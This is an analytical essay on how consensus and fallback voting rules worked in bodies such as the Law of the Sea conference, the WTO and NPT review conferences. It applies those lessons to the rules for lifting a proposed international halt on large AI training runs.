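Tommy Koh of Singapore became president of the conference after Amerasinghe died in 1980. The conference had given itself until 30 April 1982 to finish. On 7 April, Koh explained how he would apply the rules (United Nations, *Statement by the President of the Conference at the 167th plenary meeting*, 1982). Delegations could submit formal amendments from 8 to 13 April. He would then defer any vote on them for eight calendar days, two fewer than the maximum, and the conference would have to decide by 23 April whether it had exhausted its efforts to agree.

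The secretariat received 30 amendments, according to the United Nations' *168th Plenary meeting* (1982). A Soviet delegate later spoke of more than 200, probably because he counted each change separately. Ratiner introduced the most ambitious amendment for the United States and several other industrialised countries. It would guarantee the biggest contributors seats on the Authority's Council and let groups of states with a common interest block some of its decisions.

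The draft also provided for a review conference, at which two thirds of the parties could eventually adopt amendments to the mining system that would bind the rest. Ratiner saw no reason for governments that had spent years seeking everyone's consent to let a majority change the result without it. He wanted such amendments to take effect only if every party ratified them. The United States was negotiating under a rule that made it hard to outvote, and it refused to accept weaker protection against later amendments.

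Eleven smaller industrialised countries, led by Norway's Jens Evensen, offered a compromise. Evensen thought the impasse came from both the size of the American demands and the Group of 77's reluctance to negotiate on them. His group proposed giving the United States a seat on the Council and removing the provision that bound states to amendments they had not ratified.

On 23 April Koh presented his report and asked the conference to find that it had exhausted its efforts. The United Nations' *174th Plenary meeting* (1982) shows how divided the delegates were:

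- The Group of 77 and the Eastern European states supported the finding.
- Japan and the United Kingdom wanted more talks but did not oppose it. France regarded it as purely procedural and thought negotiation could continue.
- The United States called it unwarranted, because delegations had been discussing new proposals until very recently.
- West Germany's delegate agreed with the Americans and said that he could not take part in any consensus on the matter.

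Koh nevertheless said that he would take the finding as agreed if he heard no objection. The record then reads "It was so decided." This was a consensus by the test of formal objection, because the record contains no objection after he asked. It was an odd consensus, though, because two delegations had just explained why they thought the finding was wrong. They may have seen little to gain from objecting, since that would have led to a vote they would almost certainly have lost.

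A smaller dispute concerned the notice period. Rule 37 required two working days' notice of a vote, and Koh had scheduled the first votes for Monday 26 April. Ratiner objected that working days ran from Monday to Friday, so the conference could not vote before the 28th. Koh replied that Saturday and Sunday would count as working days. He was short of time, but a waiting period gives little protection if the chair can decide which days count. A similar clause in an AI halt agreement should specify hours or calendar days.

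### Withdrawing the amendments

Koh did not want votes on the amendments, even though the conference could now hold them. On 26 April he reminded delegates that they had not voted on substance for eight years, and warned that adopting a divisive amendment could destroy the chance of a consensus on the whole convention. Many sponsors then withdrew their amendments, often on condition that others did the same. The United Nations' *175th Plenary meeting* (1982) records that the United States offered to drop its seabed amendments if the other sponsors dropped theirs, and did so once they had agreed. Norway and Zaire made similar offers. Iraq would give up one amendment only if the sponsors of amendments to a different article gave up theirs.

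Turkey refused to withdraw its proposal to delete Article 309. The few amendments that did go to a vote failed.

In the United Nations' *Report of the President to the Conference* (1982), dated 29 April, Koh admitted that he had been wrong to think he had finished. Both the developing and the industrialised countries had asked for more talks, and he had spent two days on them with Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee. They found one trade quite quickly. The Group of 77 stopped insisting on smaller areas for the companies that had already invested in seabed mining, and in return the Enterprise received priority for two mining sites instead of one.

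The remaining changes mostly favoured the United States and its allies. One raised the majority required for amendments at the review conference from two thirds to three quarters. Koh told the developing countries that he was asking them for a series of unilateral concessions. He said he thought American support was worth some concessions, but not unlimited ones. He conceded to the Americans that the changes looked "meagre" compared with what they had asked for.

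### The vote

On the morning of 30 April, de Soto said that the Group of 77 would accept the latest proposals if the conference adopted the convention by consensus, and he asked whether anyone had objected. Koh then read out a letter in which the head of the American delegation requested a recorded vote by roll call because the United States had "outstanding difficulties" with the package. The United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982) lasted twenty minutes, because de Soto asked for an adjournment so that his group could discuss what to do.

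Later that day the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Two delegations did not take part. The four opponents were Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a UN body for marine science. The Soviet Union and most of its allies abstained, as did the United Kingdom, West Germany and Italy. France and Japan voted in favour.

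The convention won 97 percent of the votes cast, well above the required two-thirds. The percentage is misleading, though, because many of the countries that could pay for seabed mining or carry it out abstained. Koh said he was "both surprised and disappointed" by the American decision, which also disturbed some mining companies, according to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982).

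The developing countries had made their concessions conditional on getting something in return, but they let them stand after the condition failed. The three-quarters majority, for example, is in Article 155 of the final convention. Withdrawing the changes would have meant reopening the package on the last day, and the Group of 77 probably still hoped the United States would join later.

### What the vote cost

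The main drawback was delay. The convention needed 60 ratifications, and for a decade they came almost entirely from developing countries. It entered into force on 16 November 1994, according to AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that deals with international law. By then governments had negotiated a second treaty, the 1994 Agreement, which rewrote Part XI before the Authority had licensed any mining.

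The Agreement removed the production ceiling, the obligation to transfer mining technology and the provision that let a majority amend the mining system at a review conference. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Council if the country joined. Under its new voting rules for ordinary questions of substance, the Council first seeks consensus. If consensus fails, two thirds can decide, unless a majority within any of four groups of members is opposed. Two of the groups, which represent the largest consumers of the metals and the largest investors in mining, have four members each, so three governments can be enough to block a decision. Ratiner had asked for much the same thing in April 1982.

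Most industrialised countries then joined. The United States had obtained most of what it wanted and signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention, so the country is still not bound by either.

The vote was only partly to blame for this. The American government opposed Part XI before anyone voted, and under pure consensus it could have stopped the convention. Most other parts of the convention soon proved their value. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow its rules on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation. The 1994 concessions also had other causes. Metal prices had fallen, the Cold War had ended, and seabed mining looked much less profitable than it had in the 1970s.

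Still, the majority made concessions in 1994 that it had refused to make in 1982. The vote let it finish the text, but could not make the states with the money and technology take part. The long search for consensus was partly a way to find out what those states would accept, and the disagreement over Part XI was still unresolved when the conference stopped searching.

### Shorter waits in later treaties

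Other bodies have since combined consensus with a vote, usually with simpler rules and a shorter deferral period.

| Body | Deferral period | Majority if there is still no consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea conference | Up to 10 days at first, with further deferrals possible | Two thirds of those present and voting, including more than half of the participating states |
| Review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 48 hours | Two thirds of those present and voting |
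| Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 hours | Two thirds of those present and voting |
| Nuclear ban treaty, for amendments | None | Two thirds of all parties |
| Seabed Authority's Council, ordinary questions since 1994 | No fixed period | Two thirds of those present and voting, unless a majority in any of four groups is opposed |

Under the first three rules, the presiding officer has to use the wait to look for agreement. The two weapons treaties require no separate finding that efforts to reach agreement are exhausted, so the vote can go ahead once the wait is over. A published draft of an AI treaty also has a 24-hour clause.

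The length of the wait seems to matter less than whether members are willing to vote. The chemical weapons conference has used its fallback vote on very contentious questions. In April 2021 it voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights as a member after inspectors had attributed chemical attacks to its air force. The nuclear review conferences have a similar rule, but when Russia alone objected to the final document in August 2022, members did not vote and the conference ended without a final document. A document that a nuclear power had voted against would have had little value as a common position, and other governments may have feared being outvoted next time.

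The prospect of a vote can also influence a decision when no vote is held. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and a conference in 1995 had to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Supporters of an indefinite extension collected signatures until they clearly had a majority. The conference then extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote and noted in its decision that a majority existed. Governments that would have preferred a fixed period had little to gain by insisting on a vote they would lose.

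### Mining rules that still need consensus

The negotiators left some decisions without a vote in reserve. The 1994 Agreement kept the requirement that the Seabed Authority's Council adopt mining regulations by consensus. If a member would object, the Council's President chairs a conciliation committee, and the whole procedure can take up to 31 days. The search for agreement has a time limit, as it does under rule 37, but no vote follows if it fails.

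In April 1982, Ratiner warned that the draft convention, which allowed mining only in accordance with the Authority's rules, could in effect impose a moratorium until those rules existed. The drafters partly addressed his concern for minerals other than the metallic nodules that interested companies at the time. If any member asked for rules on another mineral, the Council would have three years to adopt them. The convention did not specify what would happen if the Council missed the deadline.

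The 1994 Agreement also lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract ask the Council to complete the regulations within two years. If the Council fails, it must still consider the application and, on the wording of the Agreement, provisionally approve it. Governments disagree about how much freedom this leaves the Council to refuse. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of the four groups. The Council needs consensus to adopt the general rules, but a recommended plan counts as approved if the Council takes no decision in time, normally 60 days.

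Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsors a subsidiary of a Canadian mining company, used the two-year clause in the summer of 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any regulations. The Council then aimed to finish them in 2025 but did not adopt them at its July session that year. Meanwhile, a growing number of governments called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Consensus has so far helped the opponents of mining, because they can keep the seabed closed without winning a vote.

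An AI halt that members could lift only by consensus would give the same advantage to those who wanted to keep it, but only while every country able to train a very large model remained a member. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea convention, so it does not accept that it must wait for the Council. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to speed up permits for mining on the international seabed under a 1980 US law.

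## Why do states that disagree stay silent, and when do they object?

In April 1982, West Germany's delegate told the Law of the Sea conference that he could not take part in a consensus, and then said nothing when the president asked for objections. Governments that oppose seabed mining have withheld their consent much more readily. In both cases a formal objection would have prevented consensus, so the definition of consensus can't explain the difference. It probably depends more on what a government expects to lose or gain by objecting.

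### A simple model

Suppose a decision would harm a state by an amount *h*, and objecting would harm it by an amount *c*. The harm from objecting might be isolation at the meeting, retaliation by a larger country, or the loss of favours the state was hoping for. The state objects only if *h* is greater than *c*.

Under consensus, a text fails only if it would harm at least one state more than objecting would. Strict unanimity requires every state to vote for the text, and a state will not vote for one that harms it, so harm to a single state, however small, makes the text fail. This is a simplification, since other governments can also pressure a state that withholds its vote.

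If each of 15 states independently has a 10 percent chance of opposing a text, the text has about a 21 percent chance (0.9¹⁵) of passing under strict unanimity, which requires that no state oppose it. Under consensus, the text passes if no state objects. If one opponent in five would object, each state has a 2 percent chance of objecting (0.1 × 0.2), and the text has about a 74 percent chance (0.98¹⁵) of passing. In larger groups, the text is less likely to pass under either rule, but it is still more likely to pass under consensus.

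| Number of states | Passes under strict unanimity | Passes under consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 15 | 21% | 74% |
| 30 | 4% | 55% |
| 193 | Practically never | 2% |

With 15 states, about 72 percent of the texts that pass by consensus have at least one silent opponent. If objecting had fewer drawbacks, and half of all opponents objected, texts would pass only 46 percent of the time. If it had none, every opponent would object and consensus would work like strict unanimity.

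These figures treat each government's opinion as independent, but governments often act in blocs. If the 15 states formed three blocs of five, and each bloc had the same odds of opposing and objecting as a single state did before, texts would pass 73 percent of the time under strict unanimity and 94 percent under consensus. Negotiators also redraft a text until they expect it to pass. Lockwood Payton estimates that the General Assembly, with 193 members, adopts about three quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Redrafting is presumably part of the reason this share is so much higher than the 2 percent in the table.

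The harm a government suffers for objecting also depends on who else objects. Suppose five governments oppose a text that would do each of them 3 units of harm. A government that objects alone takes all the blame and suffers 5 units of harm, while one that objects along with the others suffers only 2. If each government expects to be alone, all five stay silent and the text passes, but if each expects the others to object, they all do. The same opinions can therefore produce either a smooth consensus or a sudden wave of objections, which is why a Greek objection to the Kosovo campaign in 1999 might have led other reluctant allies to object too.

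Finally, an objection may not stop the decision. A state that can be outvoted has to multiply the harm from the decision by the chance that objecting will change the outcome, then compare the result with what it would lose by objecting. For West Germany in 1982, the chance of changing the outcome was close to zero.

### How powerful states raised the cost in trade talks

The most detailed research on this subject covers the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) examines how governments launched and concluded rounds of trade talks under consensus, and distinguishes two kinds of bargaining. In law-based bargaining, governments rely on the rules, and the result leaves nobody worse off and divides the gains fairly evenly. In power-based bargaining, they use leverage from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" a process in which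 every member formally counts the same.

Steinberg found that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining. When a group of developing countries and middle powers blocked the launch of the Uruguay Round in the 1980s, the United States, the European Community and Japan renegotiated the terms. Weak states' objections had considerable influence at that stage. But governments take on binding obligations at the end of a round, and by then the large economies had changed the consequences of objecting.

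*The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009) describes how American and European negotiators agreed in 1991 on what they initially called "the power play". Both sides would withdraw from the original GATT of 1947 and sign a legally separate agreement with the same substance, which would end their obligation to give the other members their best tariff terms. They would offer those terms again only to countries that accepted all of the WTO's multilateral agreements, including several that most developing countries had previously refused.

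A developing country could still refuse the agreements, but it would now risk losing guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. That risk made refusing much harder, even though the agreements were no less harmful to the country than before.

Steinberg argues that powerful states kept consensus, instead of adopting a rule that openly gave them more votes, partly because they learned from the talks what other governments wanted and would accept. This helped them set the agenda. The arrangement, which he calls "organized hypocrisy", also let everyone uphold the principle that states are equal.

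Pressure on individual delegates is harder to document. *Power Politics in the WTO* (Kwa 2003) draws on almost 30 interviews conducted after the WTO's 2001 conference in Doha, mostly with developing-country delegates who wanted to remain anonymous. They described threats to withdraw tariff preferences and requests to their governments to recall awkward ambassadors. One interviewee described an American proposal on electronic commerce at an earlier conference in Geneva. Most developing countries opposed it at first, but they gave way one by one, with Mexico and Pakistan the last to do so. Each country that gave way would have left the remaining objectors more isolated.

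Kwa also quotes Bhagirath Lal Das, a former Indian ambassador to the GATT, whose account matches the model. He wrote that negotiators often held out almost to the end and then fell "sullenly silent", because the immediate political consequences of withholding consensus seemed worse to them than the future burden of the obligations.

Kwa's study is a work of advocacy published by Focus on the Global South, which considers the WTO deeply undemocratic. Readers cannot check the study's anonymous accounts or hear the other side. But Steinberg, a former lawyer for the US Trade Representative, also concludes that the largest economies controlled how trade rounds ended. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) similarly argues that members are not equal under the consensus rule because some are less able than others to maintain a veto.

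Developing countries gained bargaining power after 1995, although the consensus rule stayed the same. According to Steinberg, they learned to combine their demands into packages, so that a large economy could no longer split a coalition by offering one member a concession on a single issue. The United States and the European Community also signed trade agreements that promised dozens of countries favourable treatment whatever happened at the WTO, so they could not repeat the threat of 1991 against those countries. With less to lose by objecting, developing countries repeatedly blocked American and European proposals in the next round of talks.

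Computing power could provide similar leverage in an AI halt. A government that depended on another country for advanced chips might hesitate to object if its supplier wanted to end the halt.

### Ministers who lose quietly

In the Council of the European Union, governments stay silent even when the others could outvote them. Most laws need only a qualified majority, which is 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population (Le Taurillon, *The Council of the EU*). Yet ministers rarely vote against proposals. Public voting records suggest that they take about 80 percent of these decisions by consensus (Novak 2014, *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*).

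Novak thinks many ministers stay silent to avoid blame. A minister who can see that a proposal will pass gains nothing by voting against it, and the vote would show people at home that their government had lost. In *The Silence of Ministers*, Novak (2013) adds that a formal vote would reveal who the opponents were and damage the negotiations. In an essay for La Vie des idées, she argues that minorities are still defeated under this apparent consensus, but their defeat is hidden. It also makes it harder for voters to hold a minister responsible for a decision.

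*Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2013) explains consensus as a by-product of governments protecting themselves against being outvoted. In Häge's model, governments that dislike a proposal look for enough allies to block it. If several groups can each do this, nothing passes until they compromise, and the compromise satisfies nearly everyone.

Ministers who disagree may also stay silent because they follow a norm. *The institution of "consensus" in the European Union* (Heisenberg, 2005) treats consensus as an institution in its own right. If ministers expect one another to keep negotiating until everyone can accept a text, a minister who insists on a vote breaks an unwritten rule and may find colleagues less accommodating next time.

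The voting record doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict few votes against. Novak's account implies that many ministers who had too few allies to block a law were unhappy with the result, while Häge's implies that most of them got something they wanted. Deciding between the two would require evidence of what governments wanted before the negotiations began. All the explanations could also be partly right, since a minister may win a compromise on one law and hide a defeat on another.

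### Why keep a voting rule and not use it?

Lockwood Payton collected the voting rules of more than 250 international organisations created after 1943 to find out why some write both consensus and a voting rule into their founding treaties. Of the 102 that could decide by less than unanimity, 18 also provided for consensus, among them the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

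She attributes this to governments bargaining "in the shadow of the vote". They know roughly who would win a vote if the talks failed, and this affects what they will accept. At the IMF, where richer countries have more votes, major changes need 85 percent of the total. The largest shareholder held 17 percent at the time she wrote, so it could block them alone. The chair normally looks for the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote, but a sensible chair would not find that the meeting favoured a major change that the largest shareholder opposed.

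Where every state has one vote, rich countries are the ones at risk of being outvoted, so they prefer consensus to a majority vote. Poorer countries would rather decide by majority, but they also want the rich ones to take part. Lockwood Payton argues that consensus is often both sides' second choice, which makes it a natural compromise. The Law of the Sea conference is one of her examples.

She also thinks consensus makes it easier to buy support, because a government that accepts aid in return only has to keep quiet, whereas in a recorded vote it would have to back the proposal publicly. She admits that such deals are very hard to observe, and suggests inferring them when a consensus appears despite deep divisions between blocs. This is weak evidence, because compromise or fear of isolation would produce the same result.

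Her statistical test is inconclusive too. She expected major powers to favour written consensus rules. At least one major power had helped create 78 percent of the organisations with such a rule, against 59 percent of those with only a voting rule. With only 18 organisations in the first group, the difference was not statistically significant. Her data also cover only written rules, so they leave out the General Assembly's practice of deciding without a vote.

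*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* argues that the WTO should make more use of this effect. WTO members almost never vote, so the threat of a vote has little influence on them. The article proposes a "visible shadow of a vote" to help members reach consensus.

### The Conference on Disarmament

Consensus can also fail because states face too few consequences for objecting. In 1978 the General Assembly called for a single forum of limited size to negotiate disarmament treaties by consensus. That forum, now the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, has not held substantive negotiations since it finished work on a nuclear test ban in 1996.

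Members of the Conference on Disarmament have different priorities. Some give priority to a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Others want a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, or binding promises that nuclear powers will not attack countries that have none. Members need consensus on a programme of work before they can negotiate any of these, so one government can prevent talks from starting.

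A state risks little by objecting to a programme of work before treaty negotiations begin. It can present the objection as a dispute about procedure, and the other states lose only the chance to negotiate a treaty they might never have finished. They could retaliate, but few governments would damage an important relationship over a programme of work.

States that oppose a proposal may also stay silent when they can rely on another state to object. Ebo and Prizeman observe that the consensus rule lets states "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, even when a wider group agrees with it. One objection is enough to stop a proposal, so the other opponents get the outcome they want without objecting themselves. In the Geneva trade talks, by contrast, the last objectors gave in because no other governments were still objecting with them. In both cases, the number of governments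 that object is a poor measure of how many are opposed.

The long deadlock also shows how badly the assumption of independence can fail over time. With the odds used earlier, the Conference's 65 members would reach consensus about 27 percent of the time. If they made one independent attempt each year, the chance of 25 consecutive failures would be about 1 in 2,500. But objections carry over from year to year because the security interests behind them change slowly.

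### Taking the test ban to New York

In 1996, India would not accept the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, so the Conference on Disarmament could not adopt it by consensus. Australia found that almost every other state supported the treaty, submitted it to the General Assembly and asked the Assembly to resume its session. The Assembly adopted the treaty by vote in resolution 50/245, with India voting against. In 2013, supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty also took that treaty to the Assembly for a vote.

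Governments were nervous about setting a precedent. According to Ebo and Prizeman, Russia wrote to the Assembly's president that the move departed from established practice, and that it accepted this only because of the "exceptional nature of the situation". Australia also said that the move should set no precedent. Nuclear powers that supported this treaty could easily imagine a majority using the same method to adopt a treaty they opposed.

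The vote solved only part of the problem, because the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 listed states have ratified it. India, one of the 44, has not even signed it, and other listed states have also held out. Thirty years after the vote, diplomats were still negotiating language about bringing the treaty into force.

### Three failed review conferences

The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons and five have promised to pursue disarmament, normally meet every five years to review it. They may vote if they cannot reach consensus, but they have never adopted a final document by vote. The last three conferences produced no final document.

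| Year | Main dispute on the last day | Who blocked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons | The United States |
| 2022 | References to Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | Russia |
| 2026 | A paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme | Nobody formally, because the president put no text forward |

In 2015 the United States refused to join the consensus and blamed the failure on states that had shown no flexibility over the Middle East conference. Russia was just as open to blame in 2022, when it alone objected. Embarrassment does not seem to have deterred either government.

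The 2026 conference ended differently, without consensus. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes four weeks of talks in New York led by Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, who produced four versions of a final document. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he told delegates on 22 May, the last day. To try to reach agreement, he had removed criticism of states that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, a reference to no first use of nuclear weapons, and a passage on North Korea.

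One paragraph of the draft was still in brackets, meaning that diplomats had not agreed on its wording. It expressed concern about breaches of nuclear inspection agreements and said that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing unnamed diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran would have objected if the paragraph had stayed in, and the United States probably would have objected if Viet had removed it.

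Viet could have put the draft to the meeting anyway. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls this one of a president's strongest tools, because no delegation wants to be seen as the only one blocking agreement, and anyone who objects to a formal text must do so openly. Instead, Viet announced that the conference could not reach agreement and would not consider the document for adoption.

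By doing this, he spared both governments most of the consequences of objecting. *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* reports that some delegations thanked him for not deepening their divisions, and that many had concerns about the draft. Because they had no text to decide on, none of them had to say whether those concerns were serious enough to block it. The American delegate said his government had been ready to join the consensus and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage, while Iran blamed the nuclear powers.

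Putting the draft forward might not have worked. Iran had been at war with the United States earlier that year and had little goodwill in Washington left to lose by objecting. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to the weakened text, even among the treaty's traditional supporters. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to the war and to the five recognised nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

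A state also loses little by objecting at these conferences, because the treaty continues without a final document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters that all its legal obligations remained, though she also urged governments to take three failures in a row very seriously. Elbahtimy finds the first point too comforting because, in his view, a treaty depends on its members' political support as well as its text, and each failure weakens that support. Both can be right, since the damage builds up slowly and all the members share it, so a single objector bears little of it.

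### Has consensus become a veto?

Mexico has sharply criticised the use of consensus in disarmament talks. In October 2024 it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that states should aspire to consensus together but not be required to reach it. It argued that the "veto power" over procedure in the Conference on Disarmament helped to paralyse the forum and always served a few states. Three months later in Geneva, Canada called for an end to "de facto vetoes".

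Defenders of consensus reply that a security agreement is worth little without the states it is meant to bind. A majority can adopt a disarmament plan that nuclear powers reject, but cannot carry it out. Many governments also see consensus as protection for their most basic interests, and might leave a body that could outvote them on their own defence.

The argument also applies outside disarmament. Kleine (2008) contends that EU governments' informal departures from their formal rules help keep cooperation self-enforcing, meaning that governments cooperate because they benefit, not because anyone compels them. A majority may gain more from a government's continued cooperation than from outvoting it on something it cannot accept.

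Both sides can cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as evidence. Its supporters negotiated it outside the consensus forums and adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. None of the nuclear powers took part. France said the treaty would "not lead to any weapons being dismantled", and so far it has not. But the supporters wanted to put pressure on the nuclear powers and to establish that the weapons are unacceptable. They could do that without the nuclear powers' consent, which they would have needed even to start negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament.

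Whether a veto is reasonable seems to depend on what the decision requires of the objecting state. Ebo and Prizeman accept that measures on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them, but think more flexible rules could work for some humanitarian limits on warfare. They suggest that governments could require consensus for decisions that each state must implement at home, and set a lower threshold for political declarations. They also raise the possibility of dropping consensus for procedural decisions. This would address Mexico's complaint, and a state that lost a vote on starting negotiations could still refuse to join the resulting treaty.

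It would be harder to apply where governments disagree about what counts as procedure. A nuclear-armed state might see a negotiating mandate as the first step towards a treaty aimed at its own weapons, and so treat the decision to begin negotiations as substantive.

Some members of the nuclear ban treaty wanted to make sure that no single state could block a decision, while others preferred to keep something close to a veto. They agreed to seek consensus first and, if that fails, to decide by a two-thirds vote without a waiting period. At their first three meetings they adopted every decision by consensus, even though they disagreed over matters such as a trust fund for victims.

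## What do proposals for an AI halt say about who may end it?

As of early December 2026, no international AI halt is in force. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to halt it. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both have so far refused to slow its development through regulation.

Individual companies have paused or delayed training on their own. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI decided both when the pause began and when it ended. The researchers who tested Astra told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

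Its rival Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should at least have the option of a pause. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, the company thought a pause would require several developers in several countries to stop at once, under rules that everyone could verify. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several levels of agreement between governments. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, they include a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which would be much harder to negotiate.

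A few researchers have drafted whole agreements. These drafts describe the training limits and inspections in detail, but their rules for lifting a halt are shorter and sometimes contradict each other.

### The treaty published with a book

The proposal with the most detailed voting rules is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would lead to human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods. The treaty's drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they call their numbers guesses. Gaps in the text are therefore unsurprising, but real negotiators would have to fill them.

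Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times the 10²⁴ limit to train, according to *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's short guide to its own proposed agreement.

A new International Superintelligence Agency would administer the treaty. All parties would meet in a Conference at least once a year, but an Executive Council of 15 members would make most decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other ten members would be elected for two-year terms. Each Council member would have one vote and none would have a veto. A quorum would be two thirds of the Council, or ten members. A Director-General would head the agency's technical staff.

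| Decision | Who takes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training limit | Council, on a proposal from the technical staff | Consensus or, after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting |
| Changing the limit urgently | Director-General | No vote for 30 days, then the Council's approval |
| Exempting an activity from the limit | Council | A two-thirds vote, for activities the Director-General considers safe |
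| Allowing a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency | Approval, or 30 days without a reply |
| Amending the treaty | All parties | Acceptance with no negative votes |
| Amending it on the Council's recommendation | All parties | No rejection within 90 days |

The 24-hour wait matches the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the vote that follows here requires only a simple majority, rather than the Convention's two thirds. With only ten members present, six votes could change the limit, or fewer if some abstained.

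### Which rule covers a higher limit?

Under Articles III and IV, the Council could apparently raise the limit by a majority vote. That would make it easier to raise the limit for everyone than to grant one exception. A government that wanted to train a large medical model would need a two-thirds vote for an exception. If it fell short, it could propose a higher limit for all models, which would need only a majority. The drafters were probably thinking of lowering the limit as training methods improved, but the text covers changes in either direction.

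Even the size of that majority is uncertain. The Council's general voting rule requires "a majority" without adding "present and voting", so it could mean eight of the 15 members.

Under Article XIV, however, "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles need an amendment, which any party can block. Doubling the limit would presumably be a technical change, but raising it to 10³⁰ FLOP would legalise every training run to date without changing the treaty's stated purpose. The draft has no test for when a higher limit becomes a fundamental revision. A government that objected could start the dispute procedure in Article XI, but the Council hears those disputes, and a majority of it would have just approved the increase.

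A majority still couldn't end the halt completely. Article I separately forbids anyone to develop superintelligence, however little computing power it takes, and removing that ban would clearly require an amendment.

The drafters also suggest that a real treaty might leave out figures like these, and they move many other details to annexes. If negotiators put the training limit in an annex, the Conference, where every party has a vote, would have to approve any change on the Council's recommendation. The draft sets a quorum for the Conference but doesn't specify what majority it needs.

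The Director-General could use the urgent power to raise the limit. The power applies when "inaction poses a security risk", which suggests lowering the limit, but if a country outside the treaty was training a very large model, a Director-General might decide that members needed to catch up. The change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval, but a developer could train a model in that time and would still have it after the old limit returned. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, the chip the draft uses to measure computing capacity, can in theory perform almost 10¹⁹ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, they would get through about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, ten times the old limit.

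### Silence, review and withdrawal

The draft treats silence as consent in two places. In one, the agency has 30 days to answer a request for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run may go ahead if the agency doesn't reply. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, so the clause mostly guards against requests being ignored. Governments can appeal against excessive delays. The clause can't lift the halt because it applies only to runs below the limit.

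The draft writes the range for reporting and approval as fixed numbers, which could still cause trouble after a lifting decision. If the Council raised the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP and forgot to change this clause, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal, but on a literal reading nobody would have to report it, even though the agency would still be checking smaller runs.

The second use of silence matters more because it could end the whole halt while many parties did nothing. Normally, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all parties must then accept it "with no negative votes", which leaves unclear whether a government that never replies has accepted. But if the Council recommends the amendment, a silence procedure applies, and the amendment passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

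The draft treaty has no end date. A conference would review it every three years, but the draft gives that conference no power to terminate it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide in 1995 how long to extend it. Under this draft, supporters of the halt would never need to win a vote to keep it in place, as long as they could block changes to the limit.

A government can withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must let the agency supervise the removal or disabling of its large chip clusters. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence. As a last resort, Article XII allows cyberattacks and military strikes. Under these terms, leaving the treaty would not free a government from the halt, although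 the halt would be very hard to enforce against the United States or China.

### An agreement with two vetoes

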